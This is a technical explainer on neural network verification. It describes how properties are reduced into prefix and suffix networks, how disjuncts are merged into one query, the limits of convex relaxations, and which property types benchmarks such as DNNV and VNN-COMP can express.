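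The printed algorithm does worse on the diamond of inputs whose absolute changes from a given point total at most ε. In two dimensions, four inequalities describe the diamond, and each involves both inputs. No single inequality bounds either input, so all the bounds stay infinite and the algorithm cannot build a usable prefix, even though the diamond is bounded. If the property also restricts each input to [0,1], the prefix covers the whole unit square. For ε = 0.1 and a diamond entirely inside the square, the diamond fills only 2% of the square. It fills half of the smallest box around it, which has sides of 0.2.

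None of this affected the experiments, because the 2021 implementation of DNNF accepted only unions of boxes as input regions. Shriver and colleagues made this restriction to keep the implementation simple, and most properties in the literature satisfy it.

### Proof of equivalence

Shriver and colleagues prove that the reduced problems are equivalid with the original, using one lemma for each part of the construction and then a theorem for the whole set. The argument below follows their order and fills in a few gaps.

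For each disjunct D, the prefix enforces the bounds on individual inputs, and the suffix handles the other inequalities. Rearranging the terms of an inequality does not change which points satisfy it. Neither does replacing < with ≤ and lowering the constant, provided that the computer can represent no value between the old constant and the new one. The suffix's part of D therefore holds at x exactly when Az ≤ b, where z = (N(x), x).

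The suffix score s(x), which is the sum of the hidden units' outputs, is 0 exactly when Az ≤ b. If every inequality holds, every hidden unit outputs 0, so the sum is 0. If some inequality fails, its unit outputs a positive number, and the sum is positive because no unit's output is negative. The suffix therefore predicts class 1 exactly when Az ≤ b.

The proof for the prefix must show that it reaches every input that could satisfy D. Let B be the box of inputs between lb and ub. Every such input lies in B, since B comes from inequalities that the input satisfies. For any x in B, the point with coordinates

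uᵢ = (xᵢ − lbᵢ)/(ubᵢ − lbᵢ)

lies in the unit hypercube, and the prefix maps it to x. Conversely, the prefix maps every point of the hypercube into B.

The formula for uᵢ fails when a property fixes an input at a single value, because it divides by ubᵢ − lbᵢ, which is then zero. The published proof inverts the prefix and so overlooks this case. The conclusion still holds, since the prefix returns the fixed value whatever uᵢ is. Contradictory bounds are more dangerous. If a disjunct requires both x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 1, the algorithm sets lb = 3 and ub = 1, and the prefix computes 3 − 2u, which ranges from 1 to 3. Every value in that range breaks at least one bound, but a suffix without the rows for those bounds would not detect this. An implementation should discard such a disjunct, because no input can satisfy it.

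For a disjunct with consistent bounds, these steps together show that the reduced network predicts class 1 at u exactly when x = P(u) satisfies the whole of D. Now let D₁ to D_k be all the disjuncts, and let N₁ to N_k be the corresponding networks. The theorem states that

N satisfies the property ⇔ for every i and every u in [0,1]ⁿ, Nᵢ(u)₀ > Nᵢ(u)₁.

Suppose first that some reduced problem fails, so that Nᵢ predicts class 1 at a point u. Then x = P(u) satisfies Dᵢ. The negated property is the "or" of all the disjuncts, so x also satisfies the negated property and therefore violates the original one.

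Suppose instead that the original property fails at some input x. Then x satisfies the negated property and therefore at least one disjunct Dᵢ. Since x lies in that disjunct's box, the prefix maps some u to x, and Nᵢ predicts class 1 at u. The reduced problem for Nᵢ therefore fails, which completes the proof.

A falsifier relies on the fact that any violation of a reduced problem gives a violation of the original property. If an attack flips the class at u, then the input P(u) violates the original property. The user has to apply the prefix P to u before inspecting the result, since u itself may look nothing like a valid input. A verifier relies on the converse, that any violation of the original property gives a violation of at least one reduced problem. Proving all k reduced problems therefore rules out every violation of the original property.

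The distinction is useful for judging mistakes in an implementation, because a given mistake often damages only one of the two guarantees.

| Fault | Is a reported violation genuine? | Does a full set of proofs carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The suffix lacks a needed inequality | Not always | Yes |
| The box is larger than necessary, but the suffix is complete | Yes | Yes |
| The box leaves out some permitted inputs | Yes | Not always |
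| A disjunct is missing | Yes | Not always |

Running the original network exposes a spurious violation, but no comparably cheap test reveals that a box was too small or a disjunct missing.

In *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks*, Shriver (2022) also applies this approach to networks and models of their environment. He rewrites them into subproblems that existing tools support, and again requires that the results map back to the original problem.

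### The variant in DNNV

Most verifiers already let the user specify an input region, so they do not need the prefix. In the DNNV paper, Shriver and colleagues therefore leave the input constraints outside the network. Their algorithm separates each disjunct into inequalities on the inputs and inequalities on the outputs. The matrix A covers only the outputs and has m columns instead of m + n. The new network is N′(x) = S(N(x)), with no prefix and no bypass, and the property to check is

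for all x that satisfy the disjunct's input constraints: N′(x)₀ > N′(x)₁.

For the Fashion-MNIST property about coats, the suffix compares scores with each other instead of with constants. The unit that checks whether "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker" has weight 1 on pullover, weight −1 on sneaker and a bias of essentially 0. If the scores are 4.0 for coat, 3.1 for pullover and 2.5 for sneaker, with all the others below 4.0, that unit outputs 0.6 and the network predicts "no violation". If the pullover score drops to 2.1, all the units output 0 and the network predicts "violation".

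This variant produces a simpler network but requires a verifier that supports more general input regions. In the example with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the suffix would contain only max(0, 0.9 − y), and the input region would be a triangle. A verifier that accepts only boxes could not handle this problem, whereas the full version with the bypass would reduce the input region to a hypercube. The DNNV algorithm also cannot represent an inequality that mixes inputs and outputs, such as y ≥ x₁.

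DNNV can target two kinds of property because verifiers accept different kinds. MIPVerify requires robustness properties, and Reluplex requires reachability properties. *Property Reduction*, a page of DNNV's documentation, explains that only the final property changes between the two. Output 0 must be greater than output 1 for a robustness tool, and greater than 0 for a reachability tool. Since output 1 is always 0, both conditions mean s(x) > 0, and a reachability tool could do without output 1.

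The proof of equivalence is shorter because it no longer needs the step about the prefix. (The proof printed in the DNNV paper still refers to the unit hypercube, although the algorithm beside it uses the original input constraints. Replacing the hypercube with those constraints corrects the proof.) A violation found by the verifier is already an input to the original network, so the user does not have to convert it. DNNV still runs the original network on that input to confirm that it violates the original property.

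Some verifiers would still benefit from a prefix. MIPVerify accepts only hypercubes as input regions, so it could not run a benchmark of 500 robustness properties for handwritten digits. Shriver and colleagues note that a reduction can remove this obstacle for fully connected networks, but DNNV did not support it for convolutional ones, and one of the benchmark's four networks was convolutional. A likely reason is that a prefix followed by a fully connected layer is equivalent to a single fully connected layer with weights W₁·diag(ub − lb) and bias W₁·lb + b₁, where W₁ and b₁ are the original layer's weights and bias. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it generally cannot incorporate a prefix that shifts each pixel by a different amount.

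## Merging the cases into a single query

Shriver and colleagues' reduction produces a separate query for each disjunct, but the user often wants to know only whether some input satisfies at least one of them. If a few more layers can compute the "or" of the disjuncts, a single query with a single output is enough.

### One output for the whole property

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) converts every problem to one canonical form so that verifiers can be compared on equal terms. The modified network has a single output, and the property fails if that output can become negative. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this form but makes its inequalities strict, so the output must be positive on every permitted input.

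For a property with one inequality, c·y > b, the reduction adds a linear layer that computes c·y − b. One example is a small network that computes −|x₁ + x₂| for inputs between −2 and 2, and its output must stay above −5. The added layer outputs 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, which has a minimum of 1, so the property holds with a margin of 1.

An "or" becomes a maximum, because at least one of several numbers is positive exactly when the largest is. An "and" becomes a minimum. A max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest of its inputs, can compute both, since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). DroNet's rule requires P > 0.1 or −5 ≤ S ≤ 5, so its canonical output is

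f = max(P − 0.1, min(S + 5, 5 − S)).

This formula encodes the property itself, whereas the suffix encodes a violation. The formula needs neither negation nor DNF. For example, the negation of the rule that at least one of 20 outputs must stay within its range has over a million disjuncts in DNF. The canonical form of the rule takes only 20 minima, one for each range, and 19 pairwise maxima to combine them. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion doesn't make a problem easier to solve. It does let one procedure handle a property with several "ors", which earlier work had split into separate queries.

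An output of exactly 0 is ambiguous. A DroNet frame with S = 5° and P = 0.05 gives f = 0 and obeys the rule, while a frame with S = 12° and P = 0.1 also gives f = 0 but breaks it. The 2020 version counts every output of 0 or less as a counterexample, which is correct only if all the inequalities in the property are strict. One can make the limits on S strict by moving each one outwards to the next representable number. The 2017 version uses "≥" in its properties but also searches for outputs of 0 or less, so it can report a boundary point that satisfies the property as a counterexample.

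Outputs of exactly 0 also caused errors in the experiments. On a benchmark of 500 collision-detection problems, some of the solvers Bunel and colleagues tested stopped as soon as they found a solution with an output of 0. Because the switch constraints contained large constants, some of these solutions were not real counterexamples. A version that minimised the output, instead of accepting any value up to 0, got all 500 right. Minimising a suffix score would not help in the same way, because the score is 0 at every violation and never goes lower.

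### The same sum with two meanings

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use the opposite sign. Their solver searches for an output above a constant c, and finding one means that the property fails. They illustrate the conversion with a network that has three outputs and the query "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". Two ReLUs and a sum turn this into

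z = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) > 0.

If the outputs are (4, 3, 2), then z = 0 + 1 = 1, and the query is satisfied because y₂ exceeds y₃. If they are (4, 3, 5), then z = 0 and neither inequality holds.

The suffix computes the same kind of sum. Here z is 0 exactly when y₂ ≤ y₁ and y₂ ≤ y₃, so by De Morgan's law a positive z means that y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃. Shriver and colleagues treat zero as the violation because each of their disjuncts is an "and", while Elboher and colleagues treat a positive value as the violation because their example is an "or".

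When every disjunct consists of a single inequality, the sum therefore merges them all without a minimum. For robustness with ten classes, one can add up ReLU(yⱼ − y_c) over the nine rivals of the correct class c. The sum is positive exactly when some rival scores higher than c, so one query replaces nine. (To count ties as violations, one adds a tiny constant inside each ReLU.)

Merging the queries need not weaken a proof. To show that the sum is always 0, a verifier must show that each difference yⱼ − y_c is at most 0, as the nine separate queries also require. Once it has an upper bound of 0 or less for a difference, it can fix the corresponding ReLU's output at 0.

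DroNet's disjuncts have two inequalities each, so this shortcut does not work for them. A sum of ReLUs for the opposite inequalities would be positive whenever at least one condition held, for example when the collision probability was low and the drone flew straight ahead.

### Taking the minimum of the suffix scores

Let s₁ to s_k be the suffix scores for k disjuncts. None of them can be negative, so at least one is 0 exactly when the smallest is 0. The merged query therefore asks whether min(s₁, …, s_k) can be 0. A ReLU can compute the minimum of two scores:

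min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If a = 5 and b = 2, this gives 5 − 3 = 2. If a = 2 and b = 5, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is again 2.

DroNet's two disjuncts share the condition on the collision probability. Adding the same number to two scores adds it to their minimum, so the merged suffix needs only one unit for that condition:

s = min(max(0, S + 5), max(0, 5 − S)) + max(0, P − 0.1).

The four frames from the previous section give these values:

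| Steering S | Probability P | Left score | Right score | Merged score | Canonical output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7° | 0.05 | 0 | 12 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −3° | 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| −7° | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 12° | 0.04 | 17 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |

The merged score now detects both violations. It agrees with f on the two harmless frames only because each falls short of a violation on a single condition. A frame with −3° and 0.3 falls short on two conditions. The merged score adds the two shortfalls to get 2.2, while f takes the larger one, which is 2.

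Merging k scores takes k − 1 pairwise minima. If these are arranged like a knock-out tournament, the number of extra layers is log₂ k, rounded up. Each minimum costs one ReLU if the network format lets the value a skip a layer. Otherwise, a second ReLU has to carry it forward. Bunel and colleagues use such a carrier in their formula for the maximum, because Reluplex did not support max-pooling:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l) + l,

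where l is a lower bound on x₂. The carrier for a suffix score is simpler, because the score is never negative and so ReLU(a) = a. An unpaired score in an odd-numbered round also needs a carrier.

| Disjuncts | Extra layers | Extra ReLUs with skips | Extra ReLUs without skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 90 | 7 | 89 | 181 |

Comparing two ten-class networks produces 90 disjuncts with 18 inequalities each, so the suffixes alone contain 1,620 hidden units. A shallower circuit is sometimes possible, but it can be unwieldy. One formula in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) has at least 288 coefficients.

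All the disjuncts must also share one prefix, because the merged network has only one input. DroNet's two disjuncts cover the same images, so their prefix stays the same. But if a property with a single input x covers three intervals, [0, 1], [4, 5] and [8, 9], the common prefix must cover [0, 9], and each suffix must enforce the bounds that its separate prefix used to enforce. The suffixes therefore need the bypass. Two thirds of the search region also belongs to no disjunct.

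### Why abstraction methods want one output

Elboher and colleagues need a single output because their method replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output cannot exceed c, neither can the original's. Raising several outputs at once would not be safe. For example, if the query is y₂ > y₁, raising y₁ by more than y₂ could hide a violation.

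The method sorts hidden units by whether increasing their value raises or lowers the output, and by the sign of their outgoing weights. It splits a unit with mixed effects into up to four units, each of a different kind. It can then merge units of the same kind within a layer. If two units of the same kind raise the output and have positive outgoing weights, the merged unit takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights.

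*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input x. The original network is 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), and merging its two hidden units gives 7·ReLU(10x). When x is between 20 and 21, the original output is at most 714, while the merged output ranges from 1,400 to 1,470. The merged network is enough to prove that the original output never exceeds 2,000. But for a limit of 800 it produces a false alarm, and the method has to split the merged unit again.

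Cohen and colleagues avoid this by raising the limit for the smaller network. Its output exceeds the original's by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 throughout the range, so they only need to prove that the smaller network's output never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486. Its maximum is 1,470, which is below that limit.

Elboher and colleagues tested the original method on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. Sorting the units can increase that number to 1,200 before any merging. In the runs that finished with their better strategy for choosing the initial network, the verifier answered the query on a network with 268.8 units on average, only 13% fewer than the original's 310 (including inputs and outputs). The method still beat the unmodified verifier in most cases.

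A violation gives the lowest possible merged suffix score, but this method needs violations to score high. Negating the score and setting c just below 0 solves the problem.

### How the minimum weakens a proof

The merged query is logically equivalent to the separate ones, but a verifier that relies on approximate bounds may find it harder to prove. Suppose that two scores a and b can vary independently between 1 and 3. Checked separately, both are at least 1, so neither disjunct can produce a violation. The true minimum of the merged score

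m = a − ReLU(a − b)

is also 1. But the verifier has to bound the ReLU, whose input v = a − b ranges from −2 to 2.

The standard triangle relaxation replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with the triangle around it. If the input v ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the output t must satisfy

t ≥ 0, t ≥ v and t ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

Here the last inequality becomes t ≤ (v + 2)/2 = (a − b)/2 + 1. Since m = a − t, the verifier can conclude only that

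m ≥ a − (a − b)/2 − 1 = (a + b)/2 − 1.

At a = b = 1 this lower bound is 0. The proof needs a positive bound, so it fails, even though both separate proofs are immediate.

The relaxation is imprecise because it uses only the difference between the scores. When a = b = 1, the difference is 0, so the ReLU's true output is 0. The triangle allows an output of 1 there, because 0 lies halfway between −2, where the ReLU gives 0, and 2, where it gives 2. The verifier already has a lower bound of 1 on both a and b, but the triangle does not use it.

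If both scores range from L to U, the same calculation gives a lower bound of L − (U − L)/2. This is below L by half the width of the range, so the merged proof succeeds only if U is less than 3L. Further rounds of the tournament lower the bound more. With four independent scores between 1 and 3, it drops to −1.5, and with eight it drops to −3.75, although the true minimum is still 1. Scores from a real network depend on the same inputs and usually cannot vary independently, so the bound may be tighter if the verifier tracks that dependence.

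Rearranging the ReLUs cannot remove the problem entirely. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, written as y + ReLU(x − y). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2 instead of 1, again a loss of half the width. They prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum gives exact bounds on every input box under this relaxation. Reversing signs extends the result to the minimum.

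*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that a more precise relaxation, which considers several neurons together, can exactly bound the maximum of any number of inputs, each between 0 and 1.

A verifier can also treat the minimum as a single operation. The smaller of two numbers is at least the smaller of their lower bounds, so simple interval arithmetic gives the correct bound of 1 in the example. But treating the minimum as a single operation does not guarantee a good bound. Bunel and colleagues list the linear constraints that Planet, Ehlers's verifier, uses for max-pooling. Rewritten for this minimum, they give m ≥ a + b − 3, which is −1 at a = b = 1. On their own, these constraints are weaker here than the triangle.

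Otherwise, the verifier can split the ReLU into its two phases. If a ≥ b, then m = b, and if a ≤ b, then m = a. Both a and b are at least 1, so the proof succeeds after one split, but the verifier must again check two cases. With k scores, it can recover the original k cases by splitting the last round of the tournament first and working backwards. A verifier that starts with the early rounds may have to check many more cases.

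### One run or several

A merged query suits a tool that accepts only one output, and it lets the verifier bound the original network's hidden units once for all the disjuncts. Separate runs repeat much of that work unless the tool can store and reuse it. However, separate runs are easy to distribute. If 90 disjuncts take ten minutes each, they need 15 hours on one machine but ten minutes on 90 machines. A merged query can use those machines only if the verifier can divide the work.

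Separate runs also give more information. If a merged DroNet query returns a frame where the network steers too far right, the result doesn't show whether the network ever steers too far left. If the merged run times out, every disjunct remains undecided, even if 89 out of 90 would have been easy to prove.

One can also merge only some of the disjuncts. When comparing two ten-class networks, for example, grouping the 90 disjuncts by the first network's predicted class gives ten queries of nine disjuncts each. The disjuncts in a group share the same nine inequalities for the first network's prediction, so the suffix needs to test these only once. Adding nine inequalities for each of the second network's nine possible predictions gives 90 hidden units per query before the minimum, instead of 162. If a query fails, the user still learns which of the first network's predictions is involved.

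## Which properties can be reduced

The reduction restricts the property much more than the network. The prefix and suffix connect only to the network's inputs and outputs, so the layers in between may contain sigmoids and other functions besides ReLUs. Shriver and colleagues assume that the property's permitted inputs and its output constraints each form a union of convex polytopes, with each polytope given as a list of linear inequalities.

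### Regions of inputs

A box around an image satisfies the first assumption. So does an L1 ball, such as the diamond in the first section, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. An L2 ball, which contains every input within straight-line distance ε of a given point, does not satisfy it. Its surface is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

One remedy is to use a polytope that contains the ball. In the plane, a regular octagon around a disc extends at most about 8% beyond it. The number of inequalities needed for the same accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. A box is simpler but fits poorly. For an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

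A proof for the larger polytope also covers the ball. But a violation may lie outside the ball, so the user must check its distance from the centre. If it is outside, the original property remains undecided. With a polytope inside the ball, every violation is genuine, but a proof leaves part of the ball unchecked. The largest cube that fits inside the ball would let each of the 784 pixels change by only ε/28.

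Some regions are polytopes but are much thinner than the box around them. For example, 50 of the published properties for DAVE, a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs, concern changes in brightness. If brightening adds the same amount t to every pixel of an image c, the permitted images form a line segment. Two linear inequalities per pixel can require it to change by the same amount as the first pixel, so the segment is a polytope. But a random point in the surrounding box will practically never lie on it. A better prefix has t as its only input and computes

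x = c + t·(1, …, 1),

which reduces the search to an interval. The prefix of Shriver and colleagues cannot do this because it scales each coordinate separately.

The same idea works for curved regions if a network generates the inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 competition benchmark in which a generator distorts a handwritten digit and passes the result to a classifier. The property bounds the code that controls the distortion, not the pixels. A proof then covers only the distortions that the generator can produce, which may not be the ones that occur in practice. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, represents small camera movements with a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. These bounds also allow many images that no camera position would produce, so a violation may not correspond to any camera movement.

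The prefix also requires the input region to fit inside a finite box, which the three assumptions do not guarantee. For example, a property that covers all inputs with x₁ ≥ 0 satisfies the assumptions, but x₁ has no upper bound for the prefix to use.

### Conditions on the outputs

A bound on a score, such as y₁ ≤ 0.8, satisfies the second assumption, but a bound on a product of two outputs does not. Suppose a network outputs a voltage y₁ and a current y₂, both between 0 and 1, and the power y₁y₂ must not exceed 0.5. The violations lie above the curve y₁y₂ = 0.5, but two polytopes can bound that curve, one from each side.

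Every violation satisfies y₁ > 0.5, y₂ > 0.5 and y₁ + y₂ > 1.41, so the property holds if a verifier shows that no permitted input produces an output in this polytope. A smaller polytope, defined by y₁ + y₂ > 1.5, contains only violations, because y₁y₂ is at least y₁ + y₂ − 1 when neither output exceeds 1. The true violations fill an area of 0.153 in the unit square, compared with 0.166 for the larger polytope and 0.125 for the smaller one. The output (0.55, 0.88) lies in the larger polytope but is not a violation, because its product is 0.484. If the verifier returns such a point, the user can divide the region into smaller pieces with tighter inequalities and search again.

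Extra layers can also compute the nonlinear quantity, so that the property becomes a linear bound on a single output. The 2025 competition benchmark ml4acopf, described by Kaulen and colleagues, does this for a network that predicts how to operate a power grid. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark's designers added a second component to the network that uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to calculate how far each prediction violates the physical and operating constraints. The property then only has to limit the size of these violations.

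If the added layers compute the quantity exactly, the guarantee covers the original condition. However, the verifier must support the functions in those layers. The benchmarks listed for three of the seven tools in the 2025 contest (CORA, NeuralSAT and nnenum) did not include ml4acopf.

If a tool supports only ReLUs, the added layers can approximate the function. For example, ten straight pieces of equal width between 0 and 1 overestimate z² by at most 0.0025. If the requirement is z² ≤ 0.5, a proof that the approximation never exceeds 0.5 also holds for z². An approximate value above 0.5025 means the requirement is violated, while values between 0.5 and 0.5025 need a direct check.

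VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query multiply outputs together, but Roy and colleagues make support for nonlinear arithmetic optional for solvers. Writing y₁y₂ > 0.5 in a query therefore avoids the extra layers only if the chosen solver can handle the product.

### Polytopes that need too many inequalities

The third assumption concerns the description of a polytope, not its shape. Suppose that a property covers every blend of three pictures. The permitted inputs form a triangle with the pictures c₁, c₂ and c₃ at its corners, but the user has no list of inequalities for it. A linear layer can again help, by computing

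x = c₁ + t₂(c₂ − c₁) + t₃(c₃ − c₁).

The new inputs t₂ and t₃ only have to satisfy t₂ ≥ 0, t₃ ≥ 0 and t₂ + t₃ ≤ 1.

Converting corners to inequalities can take an enormous amount of computation. An L1 ball in n dimensions has only 2n corners, but describing it takes 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each combination of signs in the sum of absolute changes. A box is the reverse, with 2n inequalities and 2ⁿ corners. Shriver and colleagues count 50 L1 properties for DAVE as supported by their algorithm. This is true in principle, but with 30,000 inputs, the matrix for one L1 ball would have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, too many to write out.

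Extra layers avoid this without approximation. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), 60,000 ReLUs can compute the absolute changes of all 30,000 inputs. A single inequality on the sum of these changes then describes the L1 ball.

A union of polytopes can also have too many members. SAT ReLU, a synthetic benchmark in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables that must each be 0 or 1. As a union of polytopes, this input region would consist of up to 2¹⁰⁰ isolated points. The benchmark instead lets each input range over the whole interval from 0 to 1 and adds an output that is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. One formula with this effect adds up

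ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

over all the inputs. Each term equals the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring the sum to be at most 0 leaves only the 2¹⁰⁰ points. This makes the query short, but the verifier still has to solve the puzzle.

### The 2021 survey

Shriver and colleagues tested their assumptions against 17 existing benchmarks from the verifiers in their study, the 2020 verification competition and four other recent papers. The algorithm covered 16 of the 17 completely. The implementation accepted only boxes as input regions, so it fully covered 13 and partly covered two more. The four benchmarks that the implementation did not fully cover were as follows.

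| Benchmark | Properties | Covered by the algorithm | Covered by the implementation | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's handwritten digits | 7 | 7 | 6 | One property limits how much the noise differs between neighbouring pixels |
| DAVE | 200 | 200 | 50 | L1 balls, brightness and contrast |
| ImageNet | 6 | 6 | 0 | Inputs lie on the line between a picture and an adversarial example |
| Adaptive cruise control | 2 | 0 | 0 | The property concerns behaviour over time |

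Shriver and colleagues also report that the algorithm supports seven of the eight property types they found. They distinguish types by whether the property is local or global, whether the input region is a box, and whether the property concerns robustness, reachability or a difference between networks. The algorithm does not support the eighth type, the temporal cruise-control properties. One supported type, global properties that compare two networks, occurred only in a benchmark that Shriver and colleagues created themselves, so the count for the existing benchmarks alone would be six out of seven.

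The benchmarks were also very similar. The survey's figures add up to 6,631 properties, of which 6,099 (92%) are local robustness properties. This total counts the ten ACAS Xu properties twice because the competition reused them. Researchers also tend to publish problems that their own tools can handle. High coverage of these benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that the form suits what engineers want to verify. The DNNV paper lists 19 benchmarks, some of them also in the survey, and only two contain input regions that are not boxes.

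The 2025 competition was more varied. It used 25 benchmarks, 22 of which Kaulen and colleagues describe. By a rough count, nine of those 22 only require a classifier to keep the correct class throughout an input region, compared with nine of the 17 in the earlier survey. Others require that an object detector still finds an object, that a controller keeps a system safe, or that an estimate of an aircraft component's remaining life changes in the right direction.

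Some of the competition's benchmark designers did part of the reduction by hand. For example, LinearizeNN checks whether the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller stays within a margin of a linear function of its inputs. Because of a limitation of VNN-LIB, the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer. Shriver and colleagues use the same bypass.

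Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 contest kept ONNX and VNN-LIB as its formats. Before the contest, Roy and colleagues announced that it would include benchmarks in VNN-LIB 2.0, whose queries can refer to several networks.

### Comparing two networks

To reduce a property of two networks, one places them side by side, joins their inputs and their outputs, and treats the result as a single network. If both networks must receive the same input, they can share it.

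Suppose that the original network is N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 0.74x₁ − 0.32x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Rounding its weights to one decimal place gives N′(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂). The two must agree to within 0.03. The joined network outputs the pair (N, N′), and the negated property has two disjuncts, with these suffix scores:

s₁ = max(0, 0.03 − (N − N′))

s₂ = max(0, 0.03 − (N′ − N))

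(These scores omit the tiny adjustment for strict inequalities.)

| Input | N | N′ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.07 |

The input (1, 0) is a violation because the original output exceeds the rounded one by 0.04. The second disjunct has no violations, since N′ never exceeds N by more than about 0.003.

To prove this, a verifier must account for the shared input. If it bounds the two outputs separately, N lies between 0 and 0.74 and N′ between 0 and 0.7. These ranges allow N′ to exceed N by 0.7, so they are too wide to prove a tolerance of 0.03. ReluDiff, a verifier that Shriver and colleagues mention, specialises in such comparisons but accepts only fully connected networks.

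Some tools don't accept networks with parallel paths. If both networks are fully connected and have the same number of layers, one can combine each pair of corresponding layers into a larger layer. With weight matrices W and W′, the combined matrix has W in one corner, W′ in the opposite corner and zeros everywhere else. If the two layers are the same size, half of the combined matrix is zeros. TLL Verify Bench, another benchmark in the 2025 contest, uses this method to turn networks with several paths into ordinary fully connected ones.

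### Comparing two inputs

A property can also relate the outputs of one network at two different inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires the output not to fall when a particular input rises. The NN4Sys benchmark in the 2025 competition includes this requirement for networks that estimate how many database records match a query.

Consider the one-input network

N(a) = ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.8)

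for inputs between 0 and 1. Its output rises to 0.8 at a = 0.8, then falls to 0.6 at a = 1. To check monotonicity, one makes two copies of the network and gives them separate inputs a and b. The property is that if a ≤ b, then N(a) ≤ N(b). To ignore very small falls, suppose that only a drop of at least 0.05 counts as a violation. The negation then has one disjunct,

a ≤ b and N(a) ≥ N(b) + 0.05,

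and the suffix score is

s = max(0, a − b) + max(0, N(b) − N(a) + 0.05).

At (a, b) = (0.8, 1), the outputs are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0 and the tool has found a violation. At (0.2, 0.5), the outputs are 0.2 and 0.5 and the score is 0.35. At (1, 0.8), the output rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as the input falls, but the property does not apply because a > b. The score there is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

The permitted pairs (a, b) form a triangle rather than a box, so the prefix covers the whole unit square, and the bypass carries a and b to the suffix, which checks that a ≤ b. No linear prefix could map the square exactly onto the triangle, because a linear layer turns a square into a parallelogram, a line segment or a point.

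For a network with several inputs, the copies should share the inputs that do not change. If only one of five inputs differs between the two copies, the joined network needs six inputs instead of ten. If the property compares every input with one fixed reference point, a single copy is enough, because the output at the reference point is a constant.

### The objection to merged models

Roy and colleagues call merging models unsatisfactory because it prevents solvers from sharing bounds across copies of the same network and because the file the solver checks is not one of the files that run in deployment.

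In the monotonicity example, both copies receive inputs from the same interval, so any bound on a hidden unit that holds over that interval applies to both copies. A solver that treats the copies as unrelated networks computes each bound twice. It may also miss relationships between corresponding units, such as the fact that the ReLUs for a − 0.8 and b − 0.8 never differ by more than a and b do.

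A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare several networks and how they are related. It can declare two networks equal, which means they must come from the same model file. It can also declare that they have the same graph but possibly different weights, as with an original network and its lower-precision version. Their inputs and outputs must have the same shapes, but the number types may differ. The solver loads the deployed files directly and can use the declared relationship to transfer bounds or other deductions between the networks.

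Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but they do not measure the gain. A solver could search a merged model for identical parts, but the declaration makes that search unnecessary. Support for several networks is optional, and a tool can report through its command line that it accepts only one. Someone still has to merge the models for such a tool.

The concern about deployed files also applies to the prefix and suffix, because adding them produces a file that nobody deploys. This concern matters mainly for proofs, since a user can check any reported violation by running it on the deployed networks.

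### "There exists" inside "for all"

Some properties require that a suitable choice exist for every input. If there are finitely many choices, "there exists" is a long "or", so the property fits the form. The 2025 competition's object-detection benchmark, which uses a small version of the Yolo network, requires at least one bounding box to identify the right object under every permitted change to the image. The network predicts five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in total. A violation requires all the relevant boxes to fail. If all 845 are relevant and each can fail in two ways, expanding the negation gives 2⁸⁴⁵ disjuncts. The single-output form with minima and maxima avoids this expansion.

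A property is harder to reduce when it requires that at least one of infinitely many choices works. For example, a property might require that for every position of a robot, some steering angle avoids a collision. A violation is a position at which every angle fails, so one run of the network cannot confirm it. For each candidate position, the verifier would need to prove that all angles lead to a collision.

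One can remove the "there exists" by supplying a rule g that picks an angle for each position and proving that g always works. If g is a network, the reduction can join it to the rest of the model. A proof that g always works also proves the original requirement. But if g fails at some position, another angle might still work there, so the violation does not disprove the requirement.

### Probabilities

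DroNet's collision probability is an ordinary output, so a bound on it can be reduced. But a requirement such as "at most 5% of inputs may break the rule" cannot be reduced to a search for one violation, because a single violation does not refute it. In the first section's two-input example, the outputs above 0.8 come from 2% of the unit square. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the network meets the 5% limit even though violations exist.

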